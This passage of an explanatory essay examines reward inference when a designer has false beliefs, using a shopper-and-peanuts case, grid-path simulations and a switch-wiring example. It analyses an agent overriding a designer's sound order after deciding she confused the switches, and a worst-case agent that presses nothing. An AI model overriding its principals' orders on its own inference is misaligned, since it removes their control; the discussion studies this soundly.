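Designers can also be wrong about what they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plainer bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew that she had noticed only one bag, it would learn nothing from the purchase, because someone with only one option takes it regardless of their preferences.

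The researchers simulated a robot that watched a person demonstrate a path across a grid and had to learn from it how much the person minds lava and long routes. The person picked the best path from one set of paths, but the robot assumed they had picked from a different set. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned, on average, than a robot that knew the right set. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

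| Who considers the best path | How the robot's assumed set relates to the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | smaller, contained in it | 0.04 |
| Both | larger, containing it | −0.04 |
| Both | partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | larger, containing it | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | partly overlapping | 2.059 |

A negative loss means that the mistake led the robot to a better path than correct inference would have. The last row is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst of the paths the robot thinks they chose from. Suppose the person can see only two bad paths and takes the slightly shorter one. If the robot thinks they also turned down several short, safe paths, it infers that they like lava and long paths. In one of the 24 cases in this row, the robot lost 24.7.

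Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a larger set, since this makes the case in the last row less likely. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the robot's set already contains everything the shopper considered, and the problem is the extra bag. Their other suggestion, to check the set with the person, would help, because the robot could ask whether she had seen the cheaper bag.

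A designer may also have beliefs about how the robot will interpret her. If she thinks it is learning from her, she may choose her actions to teach it; otherwise, she may just do the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching always does worse than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour.

In the earlier block-building example, a block at the side fits either shape, but a block on top fits only the second, and there is a 75% chance that the person wants the second. A robot that expects no teaching builds the second shape wherever the person puts the block. If the person is trying to teach, this robot fails only when they want the first shape, which is 25% of the time. A robot that expects teaching reads a block at the side as a signal for the first shape. If the person isn't signalling, and puts the block at the side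 half the time when they want the second shape, this robot fails 37.5% of the time.

### Four ways to misjudge a belief

An agent can wrongly attribute an unexpected order to a mistake by the designer. Suppose the designer knows the wiring and rewards the left press because she wants to test the alarm. An agent with q = 0.1 decides that she has probably confused the switches and opens the door. If she rewards the left press again, that fits the agent's explanation just as well. If only one designer in a hundred really confuses the switches, the agent is wrong 84% of the time it draws this conclusion. Overriding sound orders was also the worse mistake in the off-switch example.

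The reverse failure is to miss a real mistake and learn it as a preference, as the robot does with the peanuts. Freedman and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which people consider only paths that end at the goal because they take that to be what "goal" means. In one of their grids, this rules out a path that avoids the lava, so the person has to demonstrate a long route through it. The robot thinks they rejected the safer path and badly misjudges what they want. This failure can be harder to notice than an invented mistake, because a shopper has no reason to complain when her robot keeps buying the bag she always bought, whereas a designer usually will complain when the agent overrides an order.

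Sometimes the designer's real belief isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose she thinks the left switch turns on a light in the corridor, and she wants the light on. The agent considers only two goals and two versions of the wiring. With q = 0.1, it again becomes 68% sure that she wants the door. Checking how well its explanations fit the data won't reveal the problem, because two of them predict her rewards perfectly. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on safe behaviour when a person does something it thought impossible, but this designer would not trigger that fallback because the agent considers everything she does possible.

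An agent can also go wrong by relying on an outdated estimate of the designer's beliefs. Suppose it is 99% sure, correctly, that she has the switches reversed. The alarm then goes off, she works out why, and she writes a new reward for pressing right. If the agent hasn't updated its estimate, the first calculation applies in mirror image. It gives only a 16% chance that she has discovered the true wiring and wants the door, and an 84% chance that she still has it backwards and wants the alarm. The agent therefore sounds the alarm in response to the first correct reward she has written. To avoid this, it has to treat the earlier alarm as evidence about what she now knows.

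### Checking the belief

In the repeated-reward example, more rewards didn't help because they all had the same two explanations. A test is useful if a confused designer and an informed one would respond to it differently. The agent could ask the designer to write a reward for a fire drill, where her goal is known. If she has the switches reversed, she will reward the right-hand switch. The agent could also ask her which switch opens the door. Suppose that in either case her answer matches her belief 95% of the time. An answer that matches the reversed wiring then multiplies the odds of that explanation by 19. For the agent that began with q = 0.01, the probability that the door is her goal rises from 16% to 78%, and a second independent answer of this kind raises it to 99%.

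Giving the designer a known goal is the more dependable test if she has trouble putting her beliefs into words, but it works only if she adopts that goal. The agent then doesn't have to infer what she wants during the test, so the known goal supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't provide. Learning people's errors more generally is harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties in 2019 when they tried to learn a model of behaviour in one step and the reward in another.

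Direct questions take little effort, and the agent can compare an answer about the wiring with what it knows. Answers about values are less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. But an agent has to know which belief to ask about. "Which switch opens the door?" would at least surprise the designer who thinks the left switch controls a light, while a question about the alarm alone might not.

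Rewards from several environments help only if the designer's false belief doesn't affect all of them. The same paper reports a result by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in several environments can narrow down their reward, but that result doesn't allow for false beliefs. If every room in the building has the same pair of switches and the designer has them all backwards, a reward from another room repeats the same mistake. A room where the door has an ordinary handle is much more informative. If she rewards the agent for turning the handle there, and wants the same thing in both rooms, the agent can infer that she wants doors open and that her reward for the left switch was a mistake.

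The agent can also show her the wiring and wait for a new reward. If she moves the reward to the right switch, the agent learns as much as it would from her answer to a question, and she no longer has the false belief. This works only if evidence can correct her error and she believes what the agent shows her.

When no such test is available, the agent can try to choose a policy that does reasonably well even if its model is wrong. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) adapts the maximum-entropy method for a learner whose environment works differently from the expert's. In its experiments, the adapted method performed better than the standard one under this mismatch. Skalse and Abate recommend developing more such methods.

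However, the method addresses a somewhat different problem, in which an expert acts well in one real environment and the learner has to act well in another. A designer with a false belief is an expert in an environment that doesn't exist. Robustness also works best when the two environments are fairly similar, but reversing the wiring of two switches makes them as different as they can be.

An agent could still apply the general idea to the designer's beliefs by planning for the worst explanation it can't rule out. Suppose giving her what she wants is worth 1, giving her the opposite is worth −1, and pressing nothing is worth 0. Pressing either switch could then be worth −1, so the cautious agent presses neither. A wrong value of q can't mislead it, because it doesn't use q. But it never opens the door unless it asks her which switch she thinks opens it.
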